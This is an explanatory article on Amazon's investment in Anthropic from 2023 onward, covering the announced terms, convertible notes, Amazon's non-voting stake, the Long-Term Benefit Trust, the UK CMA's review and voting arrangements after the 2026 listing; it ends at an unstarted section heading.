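# The terms of Amazon's 2023 investment in Anthropic

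## What did Amazon and Anthropic announce in September 2023?

On 25 September 2023 Amazon, the American retail and computing company, agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Amazon immediately invested $1.25 billion for a minority stake. In the same deal, Anthropic made Amazon's computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its primary cloud provider, agreed to use chips that Amazon designs, and expanded AWS customers' existing access to Claude. Amazon became an investor in Anthropic, its main supplier and a reseller of its models, while also developing models that compete with Claude. Amazon's influence over Anthropic depends partly on the legal rights that came with the investment and partly on how hard it would be for Anthropic to do without Amazon's computers. In 2023 the companies disclosed only some of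 these details.

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the machines in them, so customers pay for the computing they use and don't have to build their own. This is a convenience for most businesses, but for an AI developer computing is closer to being the main input.

### Why both companies wanted a deal

In September 2023, Anthropic was two years old. Confino (2023), in *What is Anthropic?*, traces the company to siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left the AI developer OpenAI in December 2020 and became Anthropic's chief executive and president. Anthropic's newest product was Claude 2, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies can build applications on).

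Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic investor presentation in the spring of 2023, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces its central figure, a billion dollars of spending over 18 months to build the next model. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $4B in generative AI developer Anthropic* (2023) gives a figure for the computation, ten septillion operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). SiliconANGLE treated this as a speed per second, but it only makes sense as the total for a training run. A machine sustaining a quintillion operations a second, roughly the scale of the fastest supercomputers of the time, would need about 116 days to perform that many.

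Money alone wasn't enough, because the Nvidia chips that most developers relied on were hard to get. *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report in Fortune, makes this point and puts Anthropic's previous fundraising at "more than $1 billion". A cloud company could offer both money and chips. It could also expect some of the money back, since Anthropic would spend part of it on renting computers.

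Amazon had its own reason to make a deal: AWS had no hit AI product and no well-known AI partner, although it was the largest cloud provider, with nearly a third of the market according to David Meyer in Fortune's Data Sheet newsletter. Microsoft had both through its $13 billion partnership with OpenAI, which ran ChatGPT on Microsoft's data centres. Amazon's approach had been to offer customers a choice of models through Amazon Bedrock, which it previewed in April 2023 and opened to all customers in September. Fortune (2023) described Bedrock as offering models from several developers, including Meta, Stability AI, Anthropic and Amazon itself.

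Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, a US nonprofit, saw the investment as a break from that strategy. In comments republished by the institute, Vipra also predicted that Anthropic would struggle to avoid Amazon's influence, and pointed to an announcement that covered safety but mostly promoted products. This focus on products is decent evidence that Anthropic was becoming more commercial, but weaker evidence of Amazon's power over it, since a company can seek customers without taking orders from an investor.

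### Google's earlier deal

Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did. On 3 February 2023 Google Cloud (2023), Google's computing division, announced that Anthropic had selected it as "preferred cloud provider". Google planned to build large clusters of graphics processors and TPUs, its own AI chips, for Anthropic to train and run its models on. The release did not mention Google's investment. Mollman (2023) wrote the next day that the Financial Times had reported an investment of $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, which would value Anthropic at about $3 billion. Bloomberg reported almost $400 million. SiliconANGLE's *Google invests $300M in generative AI startup Anthropic as competition looms* (2023) noted that Google supplied capital and Anthropic bought computing from Google. The later Amazon deal had the same circular structure.

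In its own post that day, Anthropic (2023) went further than Google and said it had selected Google Cloud as "its cloud provider", omitting the word "preferred". Yet Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021. These titles are loose and can change quickly. AWS became the primary provider less than eight months after Google became the preferred one. The AWS title has lasted longer, and Anthropic still described AWS as its primary provider for "mission-critical workloads" in April 2026.

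Anthropic continued to work with Google after the Amazon announcement. That day, Dario Amodei told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that the February agreement with Google would continue, and that Anthropic was using Google's chips and planned to offer its technology through Google Cloud. Within weeks, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, according to *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*.

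### The announced terms

Anthropic announced its deal with Amazon in a short post, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, and Amazon announced it in a longer press release with customer testimonials. The two accounts agree on the outline of the deal but differ on some important points.

| Term | Anthropic's post | Amazon's release |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $4 billion | Up to $4 billion |
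| Ownership | "a minority stake" | "a minority ownership position" |
| Governance | Structure "remains unchanged" | No statement |
| Cloud | AWS becomes "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads" | The same, plus a plan to run "the majority of its workloads" on AWS |
| Chips | Trainium and Inferentia "in addition to existing solutions" | Trainium and Inferentia to "build, train, and deploy its future foundation models" |
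| Chip design | Joint work on future versions | Joint work on future versions |
| Amazon Bedrock | Expanded support, including customisation of Claude | "Long-term commitment" to offer future models, and early access to customisation features |
| Amazon's own developers | Can build on Claude through Bedrock | Can build on Claude through Bedrock |
| Safety | Amazon will promote and apply "safety best practices" on Bedrock | General support for industry and White House commitments |

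The $1.25 billion figure for the first payment comes from a joint interview that Amodei and Adam Selipsky, then the head of AWS, gave to Reuters. It does not appear in either document. Amazon also told Reuters that it would not get a seat on Anthropic's board.

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company, and it may or may not come with voting rights. A company's directors appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, so an investor with a board seat takes part in those decisions and sees the papers behind them. Some investors settle for a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote. Amazon said it would not have a board seat, but left open whether it would have an observer.

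Anthropic wrote that its governance structure was unchanged and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with power to elect directors, would continue to guide the company. This rules out a deal in which Amazon took over the trustees' role or changed the board's make-up. An investor can also get contractual rights, such as a right to be consulted, without changing the structure, and Anthropic did not say whether Amazon received any.

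### Where the wording differs

The two companies' announcements differ most clearly on chips. Trainium is Amazon's chip for training models and Inferentia its chip for running them once trained; both are available only through AWS. Amazon's headline implied that Anthropic would train and deploy its future models only on those two chips. A follow-up article from Amazon likewise put its chips "at the center" of the work with Anthropic. Anthropic's wording, "in addition to existing solutions", left it free to keep using everything it already used, and Amodei's comments to Reuters about Google's chips show that this mattered in practice.

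Both documents say Anthropic would use Amazon's cloud for "mission critical workloads", the computing jobs a company can't afford to have fail. Neither defines the phrase further, except that Amazon's includes safety research and the development of future models, which make up most of Anthropic's important work. Only Amazon's document says that Anthropic planned to run a majority of its workloads on AWS. This was a plan, not an obligation, but Bloomberg soon reported that Anthropic "will move most of its software" to AWS. Neither document made the arrangement exclusive, which Meyer noted at the time as the contrast with Microsoft and OpenAI.

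Amazon also used firmer language than Anthropic about Bedrock. Anthropic tied its expanded support to customer demand and gave no duration in writing. Amazon described a "long-term commitment" covering future generations of Claude, and Selipsky told Reuters that both companies were committing to this "for many years to come". Amodei was in the same interview, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic saw the matter very differently. AWS customers would also get early access to features for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own data to make it better at that customer's work.

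Anthropic described Amazon's safety promise about Bedrock as "part of this agreement", while Amazon listed the organisations and voluntary commitments that both companies supported but made no promise specific to Bedrock. Anthropic didn't say which practices the promise covered or what would happen if Amazon neglected them, so the promise is hard to check from outside.

Only the term on Amazon's own developers is worded almost identically in both announcements, including the phrase "net-new customer experiences" for what Amazon's engineers were to create. The companies presumably agreed on that wording.

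This wording comes from the companies' announcements, not the contract. Amazon ended its release with the legal notice usual for listed companies, warning that forward-looking statements are "inherently uncertain". The notice lists "will", "plan", "train" and "use" among the words that identify such statements, so it covers practically every sentence about what Anthropic would do with Amazon's chips and data centres.

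### What the companies did not disclose

Selipsky and Amodei declined to tell Reuters how much of Anthropic Amazon would own or what the company was now worth. The last public estimates of its value, from a funding round in May 2023, ranged from more than $4 billion to nearly $5 billion. If Amazon had bought ordinary shares in a company worth $5 billion before the investment, $1.25 billion would have given it 20%, and the full $4 billion about 44%. At a value of $20 billion, the same sums would have bought about 6% and 17%, so Amazon would have held a minority stake in every case.

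The companies had not named the type of security, so it was unclear whether Amazon had bought shares. In March 2024, Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had the right to contribute this money as a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. That October, the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Amazon had invested the first $1.25 billion through a convertible note, and that the shares it could convert into would carry no voting rights.

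The conditions for the remaining $2.75 billion were also unclear, because neither company published the clause and press accounts conflicted. Reuters reported from the joint interview that either party could trigger the payment. SiliconANGLE described it as an option for Amazon, and Fortune reported in March 2024 that Amazon had the right to contribute the money until the end of that month. If Anthropic could call for the money, it could plan on having it, and Amazon could not use the second payment to pressure Anthropic. If the choice was Amazon's alone, more than two thirds of the announced total depended on Amazon's goodwill for six months. The Reuters version has the best source, since it came from the two executives who ran the companies' sides of the deal, and a right for both parties is compatible with the deadline Fortune reported.

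Neither document contained a promise by Anthropic to buy a minimum amount of computing from AWS, and neither mentioned price. So an outsider could not tell whether "primary cloud provider" described a binding purchase or an intention that Anthropic could revise.

The last omission bears most directly on Amazon's influence. Besides its notes, Amazon had a contractual right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns with the company. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* also lists a right to hear first about any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The CMA gave no date for these rights, so they may date from September 2023 or only from the second payment. Amazon disclosed the consultation rights to the CMA on 18 April 2024, nearly seven months after the announcement, in reply to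 an enquiry letter.

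## What kind of stake did Amazon buy, and how large did it become?

Amazon's "minority stake" began as two loans, the convertible notes of September 2023 and March 2024. The CMA wrote that both could convert into non-voting equity "in certain circumstances", but did not specify the circumstances in its published decision.

### Why a loan?

Before conversion, a noteholder is a creditor. The company must repay the note when it matures, and if the company fails, it must pay its creditors before its shareholders. The holder owns no part of the company, but the note gains value as the company does because the holder can swap the debt for shares at a price agreed earlier. Conversion replaces the debt with shares, which carry no right to repayment but have no limit on their value.

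The loan gave Amazon a claim ahead of shareholders if Anthropic failed, and let it convert the debt into shares at an earlier price if Anthropic succeeded. A loan without voting rights also looks less like a takeover to merger regulators, although the CMA still investigated the deal.

Anthropic got the money without giving Amazon any votes, and it would not have to repay any part of the loan that Amazon converted into shares. In return, it gave Amazon a share of its future growth, which turned out to be very expensive. Anthropic records the notes as a liability at their current value, so its reported losses grow as the company becomes more valuable. *Adding it Up*, a newsletter that compares companies' securities filings, puts the resulting charge at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic paid none of that in cash, because the charge reflects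 the rising value of shares it had promised to Amazon years earlier.

### From $4 billion to $18 billion

In November 2024 the companies announced another $4 billion investment, again in convertible notes. Amazon's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2025), shows that Amazon paid $1.3 billion of this immediately and promised the rest by the end of 2025. In 2026 it began buying shares directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds up the amounts in Amazon's report for the second quarter of that year and gets $18 billion.

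| When Amazon paid | Amount | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion | First convertible note |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion | Second convertible note |
| Late 2024 | $1.3 billion | Third convertible note |
| By the end of 2025 | $2.7 billion | More notes under the November 2024 agreement |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock, Series G funding round |
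| Second quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock, Series H funding round |

Amazon received non-voting preferred stock when it converted part of its notes in early 2025 and again in early 2026. Preferred stock ranks behind a company's debts but ahead of its common stock if the company is sold or wound up.

The first $5 billion of 2026 was part of an April agreement under which Amazon would also provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes something closer to a credit line than to the commitment to invest reported in the press. None of the $20 billion was available at the start. Amazon makes more of it available as it delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to draw it. The 2023 agreement is less clear, because press accounts conflicted over who could trigger the second payment.

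Amazon could also choose to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the facility by the same amount. After the Series H purchase, $15 billion was left. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, around May 2029. Anthropic would now issue common stock in return for any draw. At the listing price, $15 billion would buy about 181 million shares and add roughly one percentage point to Amazon's stake.

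### What the notes were worth in shares

The conversion price is the amount of debt that buys one share. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives two conversion prices for Amazon's notes, about $2.09 and about $5.05 "depending on the year", but doesn't specify which price applies to which note. The filed contracts don't settle this, because Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

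If the first note converts at $2.09 a share, Amazon's $1.25 billion buys about 598 million shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, Amazon's shares would be worth about $49.6 billion, almost 40 times what it lent.

The two prices can be checked against the final prospectus, the document Anthropic had to give investors. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal just before the listing, which would convert into 1,840,444,962 shares at an average of $3.37 each. Only one split of the principal between the two prices gives that total. About $2.2 billion at $2.09 buys 1.05 billion shares, and about $4.0 billion at $5.05 buys 0.79 billion. Since Amazon lent exactly $4 billion under the November 2024 agreement, the higher price almost certainly belongs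 to that agreement. The lower price would then apply to the roughly $2.2 billion left of the original $4 billion after Amazon converted about $1.8 billion.

The September 2023 note is less likely to have converted at $2.09. Apart from the remaining notes, Amazon had about 1.64 billion shares at the listing, which came from the $1.8 billion of converted notes and the $10 billion of preferred stock it bought in 2026. At $2.09, the converted notes would account for about 860 million shares. The Series H purchase, at $58.90 a share, accounts for another 85 million. That leaves about 700 million shares for the $5 billion Series G purchase, or roughly $7 each. That price conflicts with Amazon's valuation just before the purchase. At the end of March 2026, it valued the preferred stock it already held at $32 billion, which would be $37 a share if it held 860 million shares.

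The figures are consistent only if some of the early notes converted at well below $2.09. The oldest note is the most likely one, because Anthropic was worth least when Amazon bought that note. If so, the $49.6 billion in the example is too low. The actual conversion price is unpublished, so the example can only illustrate how the notes worked.

### How much of Anthropic does Amazon own?

The day before it set its share price, Anthropic projected in a filing that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Technopolis News also reported 14.7%, rising to 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes. Both figures assumed a price of $74 and an offering of 825 million shares. Anthropic then enlarged the offering to 980 million shares, and the final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes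 converted. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, had used their option to buy another 147 million. That lowers Amazon's stake to about 14.5%.

The size of Amazon's stake also depends on which shares the total includes. Companies promise shares to employees and others long before issuing them. Cape Fear Advisors counted all of these promised shares, including those from Amazon's notes, to get the largest total below.

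| What the total includes | Amazon's shares | Total shares | Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding in the final prospectus | 1.94 billion | 13.22 billion | 14.6% |
| The same, plus the underwriters' extra shares | 1.94 billion | 13.37 billion | 14.5% |
| Shares outstanding in the final prospectus, plus all of Amazon's notes | 3.48 billion | 14.77 billion | 23.6% |
| All shares issued or promised in the final prospectus | 3.48 billion | 18.14 billion | 19.2% |

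Amazon's contract also contains a 12% cap, which limits the conversion of notes. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. This does not fully reconcile the cap with Amazon's 14.6% stake, because notes converted into 293 million shares at the listing, when Amazon's stake was above 12% of the shares outstanding.

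The contract most likely measures the 12% cap against a larger total that includes at least some promised shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.1 billion, which falls between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion in the widest count. Leaving Amazon's unconverted notes out of the widest count gives 16.6 billion shares and a stake of 11.7%, close to the cap. Neither Lichtenberg nor Cape Fear Advisors gives the contract's definition, so the cap and the published stake can't be fully reconciled.

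The cap seems to serve Amazon more than Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the prospectus as stating that "Amazon has elected not to waive it", and the cap gives Anthropic little protection against a larger Amazon stake if Amazon can waive it. Amazon may have its own reasons for keeping its formal stake small, such as accounting rules or merger law, but it hasn't given one.

The notes that did not convert, worth 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes". At the end of each quarter, Amazon converts as many as the cap allows, and Anthropic must repay any left at maturity in cash. This makes Amazon's stake unusually hard to dilute. Issuing new shares normally reduces existing holders' percentages, but if Amazon's percentage falls below the cap, more of its notes convert into shares. The same should happen if Amazon sells some of its shares.

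The rollover notes also give Amazon some protection if the share price collapses. They convert at the lowest of the price fixed in the notes, the offer price, and a ten-day average of the market price. Anthropic's shares would have to fall more than 90% from their $83 offer price before this protection took effect.

### Gains on paper and money in the bank

The stake began to affect Amazon's profits long before Anthropic went public. Amazon (2025) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a gain of $16.8 billion, or 42% of its total pre-tax income. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other non-operating income, most of it from Anthropic.

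Amazon received none of the $16.8 billion in cash. The figure has two parts, because accounting rules treat notes and shares differently:

- Amazon estimates the current value of its notes every quarter, but keeps the increase out of its profits until the notes convert. The conversion in early 2026 moved $4.5 billion of earlier increases into profit.
- It values its preferred stock at the last price that someone paid in a comparable deal, and any change goes directly into profit. This added $12.3 billion. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's Series G round and the conversion of some notes had triggered the increase.

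Amazon's cash flow statement for the same quarter starts with net income of $30.3 billion and subtracts $15.6 billion of non-operating income, most of it the Anthropic gains, to calculate the cash the business generated. As an investor, Amazon was still putting money into Anthropic at this point. The cash it received from Anthropic came from selling it computing, a separate part of the relationship.

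These valuations are also less precise than they look. On 30 September 2026 Amazon valued its remaining notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, since a borrower also accounts for its own credit risk, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain the $15.7 billion gap. On the same day Amazon valued its preferred stock at about $56 a share and the shares underlying its notes at about $79. The preferred stock had to stay at the price of the last funding round, whereas the estimate for the notes could account for the coming listing.

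The listing replaced most of this guesswork with a market price. At $83 a share, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and its remaining notes about $128 billion, compared with the $18 billion it had invested. These figures are still estimates of what Amazon could get, because selling that many shares at once would push the price down.

### What happens when Amazon sells

Amazon holds Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the two classes have identical rights "except with respect to voting and conversion". So a Class N share has the same claim as a Class A share on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company.

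Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party. If Amazon sold 100 million shares to a pension fund, the fund would get 100 million votes, although the shares carried no votes while Amazon held them. Moving the shares to an Amazon subsidiary would not create votes, because a subsidiary is an affiliate.

This rule matters a lot for the value of the stake because a buyer of Amazon's shares gets ordinary listed stock. Amazon should therefore be able to sell at close to the market price, and so lose very little money by not having a vote, even though Class N shares are not traded on the stock exchange and investors usually pay less for shares without a vote. Each sale would also add to the number of votes held by other investors, although the founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the vote on most matters whatever Amazon does.

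## What say did Amazon get in how Anthropic is run?

Amazon's investment gave it no board seat, board observer or voting rights at Anthropic. Amazon told Reuters in September 2023 that it would have no board seat, and a spokesperson said in April 2024 that the deal gave it neither a director nor an observer role. Amazon still had no seat after it doubled its investment in November 2024, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. The CMA recorded that Amazon's notes would convert into non-voting equity. Anthropic's own announcement does not mention board seats, observers or voting rights.

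Amazon had no board observer seat at Anthropic, but its contract gave it access to the company's management. Microsoft had more access at OpenAI for a while. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft heard about it only minutes before the public did. After Altman returned, Microsoft became a board observer, which offered some protection against another surprise. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were looking into the partnership.

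### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

At most companies, shareholders elect every director. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But under that form only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which Anthropic said in 2023 pushes directors to put shareholders first. It expected AI to have large effects on people who own none of its shares, so it wanted a majority of its directors to answer partly to trustees with no money at stake.

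The trust holds Class T stock, which exists to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. By October 2026 only Shah remained from the original group, and one seat was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other trustees as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

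The trust's share of the board was meant to grow as Anthropic did.

| Period | Directors the trust can elect | Who elects the others |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | 1 of 5 | Holders of voting shares |
| From July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Holders of voting shares |
| From November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Holders of voting shares |
| From February 2026 | 4 of 7 | Holders of voting shares |
| After the November 2026 listing | 4 of 7 | Holders of voting shares, with 50.1% of the vote going to a founders' company |

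Amazon's money probably helped the trust gain its majority sooner. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the company's charter from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes the rule for this final step. The trust would gain its majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It gained the majority in November 2024, eight months after Amazon paid its second instalment in March. Anthropic's other known funding by March was well short of $6 billion, so without Amazon the trust might have waited until 2027.

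The trust was slow to use its rights. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, though the election had been planned for September 2023. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the trust's directors became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Kreps resigned the next month. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops, counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one seat that the trust had yet to fill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could then outvote the trust's three.

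Even with a full majority, the trust offers only partial protection against a large investor. It can stop the investor from taking over the board, but it does not review Anthropic's contracts with that investor. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy", which would usually include an agreement to rent more of Amazon's computers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents also deny the trustees any authority over daily management or setting strategy. The trustees work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

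### Could Amazon help to change the trust?

Anthropic said in September 2023 that its governance structure "remains unchanged". Shareholders can change the trust's powers in some circumstances, so one test of that statement is whether the deal gave Amazon any power over the trust.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust, describe three ways it could be changed in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a board majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch".

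It would have been a serious weakness if Amazon's holding had counted. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 shows that it did not. From November 2025, amending the trust's rights in the charter required 75% of the board and one of two shareholder majorities:

- 85% of all general voting power, or
- 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

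Lower thresholds applied before that date. The charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from the count throughout, and this was the only kind of share Amazon held before the listing.

Leaving Amazon's shares out of the total also stops them from blocking a change to the trust. Suppose there are 100 voting shares, and Amazon holds another 15 without votes. Under the charter's rule, 85 voting shares are enough to amend the trust. If the rule counted Amazon's shares, the threshold would be almost 98, and holders of three voting shares could block an amendment, even if Amazon did nothing.

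Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally gives even non-voting shareholders a say on charter amendments that damage the rights of their own class. This protects Amazon's shares but gives it no influence over the trust. Amazon might also be able to help enforce the trust agreement. According to Morley and colleagues, groups of shareholders who have held enough of Anthropic's equity for long enough can do this, and since they refer to equity rather than votes, Amazon's shares might count. A later comment on the AI Lab Watch post reports advice that this enforcement right is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. If that is right, Amazon could perhaps help to hold the trustees to their purpose, but could not replace them or change that purpose.

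Amazon also had no vote on the one board seat that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent its Series C and later investors. Holders of voting preferred stock elect that director, so Anthropic's largest outside backers had less formal say over the seat than much smaller funds did. In October 2026 the director was Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

Anthropic's 2023 statement was therefore accurate about the board, the trust and the votes. It left out the contract, and the public learned about that part of the deal from the UK merger regulator.

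### Rights to consult and advise

The CMA's decision of September 2024 describes Amazon's consultation rights on significant business issues, but the published text is redacted. The regulator removed the examples of significant issues, another commitment by Anthropic, and one entire category of rights. A footnote shows that this category covers five sub-clauses of the contract. It may include the right to hear first about a possible change of control, which appears in the CMA's shorter summary.

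Anthropic must consult Amazon but does not have to follow its advice. This is still more than ordinary shareholders get, since they have no right to talk to management before a major decision. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing, so management might take its advice more seriously than the contract requires. The value of the right to be consulted depends heavily on the deleted examples. A right to discuss data centre planning is a normal part of being a supplier, but a right to discuss pricing or the release of new models would come closer to Anthropic's core business.

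### What the CMA decided

The CMA can refer a deal for an in-depth merger investigation only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control and the deal passes a UK size test. Control can mean much less than a majority of votes. The lowest level, material influence, is the ability to affect how a company manages its business, including its strategy and commercial goals. The CMA considers substance over legal form and accepts that a company can gain such influence without owning shares.

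The CMA then named two features of the partnership that could count towards a finding of material influence. An agreement to supply computing or distribute a developer's models can create such influence if the developer becomes so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. The CMA had already taken this view in its decision on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral. Consultation and advice rights are also "in principle capable of contributing" to such a finding. Amazon maintained throughout that it had not acquired material influence.

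The CMA never settled the point, because the deal met neither size test. The first requires UK turnover above £70 million, and Anthropic's didn't exceed that in its last financial year. The second requires the two companies together to account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. AWS has a large share of cloud computing, but Anthropic doesn't sell cloud computing, so the deal added nothing to that share. Both companies develop AI models, but so do many competitors. The CMA tried several ways of defining the market, and the companies' combined share didn't reach 25% in any of them.

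The deal did not qualify for review because it was too small in Britain. It is wrong to say that the CMA found Amazon had no influence, a claim that may come from confusing this case with Google's. On 19 November 2024 the CMA closed its inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic, which it also found did not qualify for investigation. In that case, though, it did consider material influence, and concluded that Google had not acquired any. That conclusion doesn't apply to Amazon, which had its own contract and was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

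Anthropic would meet the turnover test today. Its worldwide sales were $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). If only 1% of them came from the UK, that would be $163 million, well over £70 million. The higher turnover doesn't reopen the 2023 deal, because the CMA must refer a completed merger within four months of its completion or of the material facts becoming known. A new agreement that increased Amazon's influence could start a new four-month period.

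### Pressure without votes

Some observers worried about informal influence from the start. On the day of the announcement, users of LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, discussed what the deal would mean for the trust. One commenter accepted that Amazon was formally just another minority investor, but argued that a company so large, with billions invested and many ways to cause Anthropic problems through AWS, would add to the pressure to commercialise aggressively. A supplier can apply such pressure without a vote by deciding who gets scarce chips first, and an investor can do so by hinting that further funding depends on the next product.

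Another commenter replied that Google was already a large investor, and that each company had less leverage because Anthropic could turn to the other. A third doubted that Anthropic could say anything useful about the matter, because a promise to resist unspoken pressure would not reassure anyone who was worried about it.

The reply about Google has held up fairly well on funding, since Google kept investing and Anthropic had many other backers by 2026. It is weaker on computing, because moving a large AI workload from one company's chips to another's takes engineering work, and a rival can't always supply enough capacity at short notice.

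CCIA, a technology trade group whose members include Amazon, made the most developed case on Amazon's side in 2024. In its response to the CMA, it argued that Amazon had a minority stake without control, that nothing in the deal was exclusive, and that Anthropic had other partners and was free to find more. It wanted regulators to look for objective signs of influence, such as a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights, and warned that investigating deals without them would deter investors from backing young companies. It also argued that a long inquiry could delay Anthropic's funding, which would weaken a competitor to larger developers.

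CCIA's strongest point is that the partnership is not exclusive, because a company that can leave is harder to pressure. Its list of more than 20 alternative cloud suppliers is less convincing, because it mixes small hosting companies with the few that could support the training of a leading model. CCIA judged the partnership only "as announced thus far", and the announcements did not mention the consultation rights, though those rights would not pass its test for objective signs of influence anyway. The CMA's broader approach would let it consider a right to advise together with dependence on the adviser's computers.

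### Votes after the listing

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights when it went public in November 2026, but Amazon still got none. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners". According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders controls 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share. The Class A shares, including those sold to the public, carry the remaining 49.9%.

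Amazon's lack of votes therefore matters less than it might seem. If every Class N share became an ordinary voting share, Amazon's stake of about 14.5% would carry roughly 7% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote everyone else combined, and the trust would keep its four seats. Amazon would have more influence only if the founders disagreed. When most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow the split among the Class A shares, so a large Class A holder could change the outcome.

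Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then elect three directors on their own, and the trust, whose share does not expire, would keep its four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, he thinks, the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees agree. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which lets them vote only on limited matters.

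Amazon's remaining formal rights are in its contracts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers give the suppliers rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that suppliers use them to apply pressure.

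## What did Anthropic commit to AWS, and how far did that bind it?

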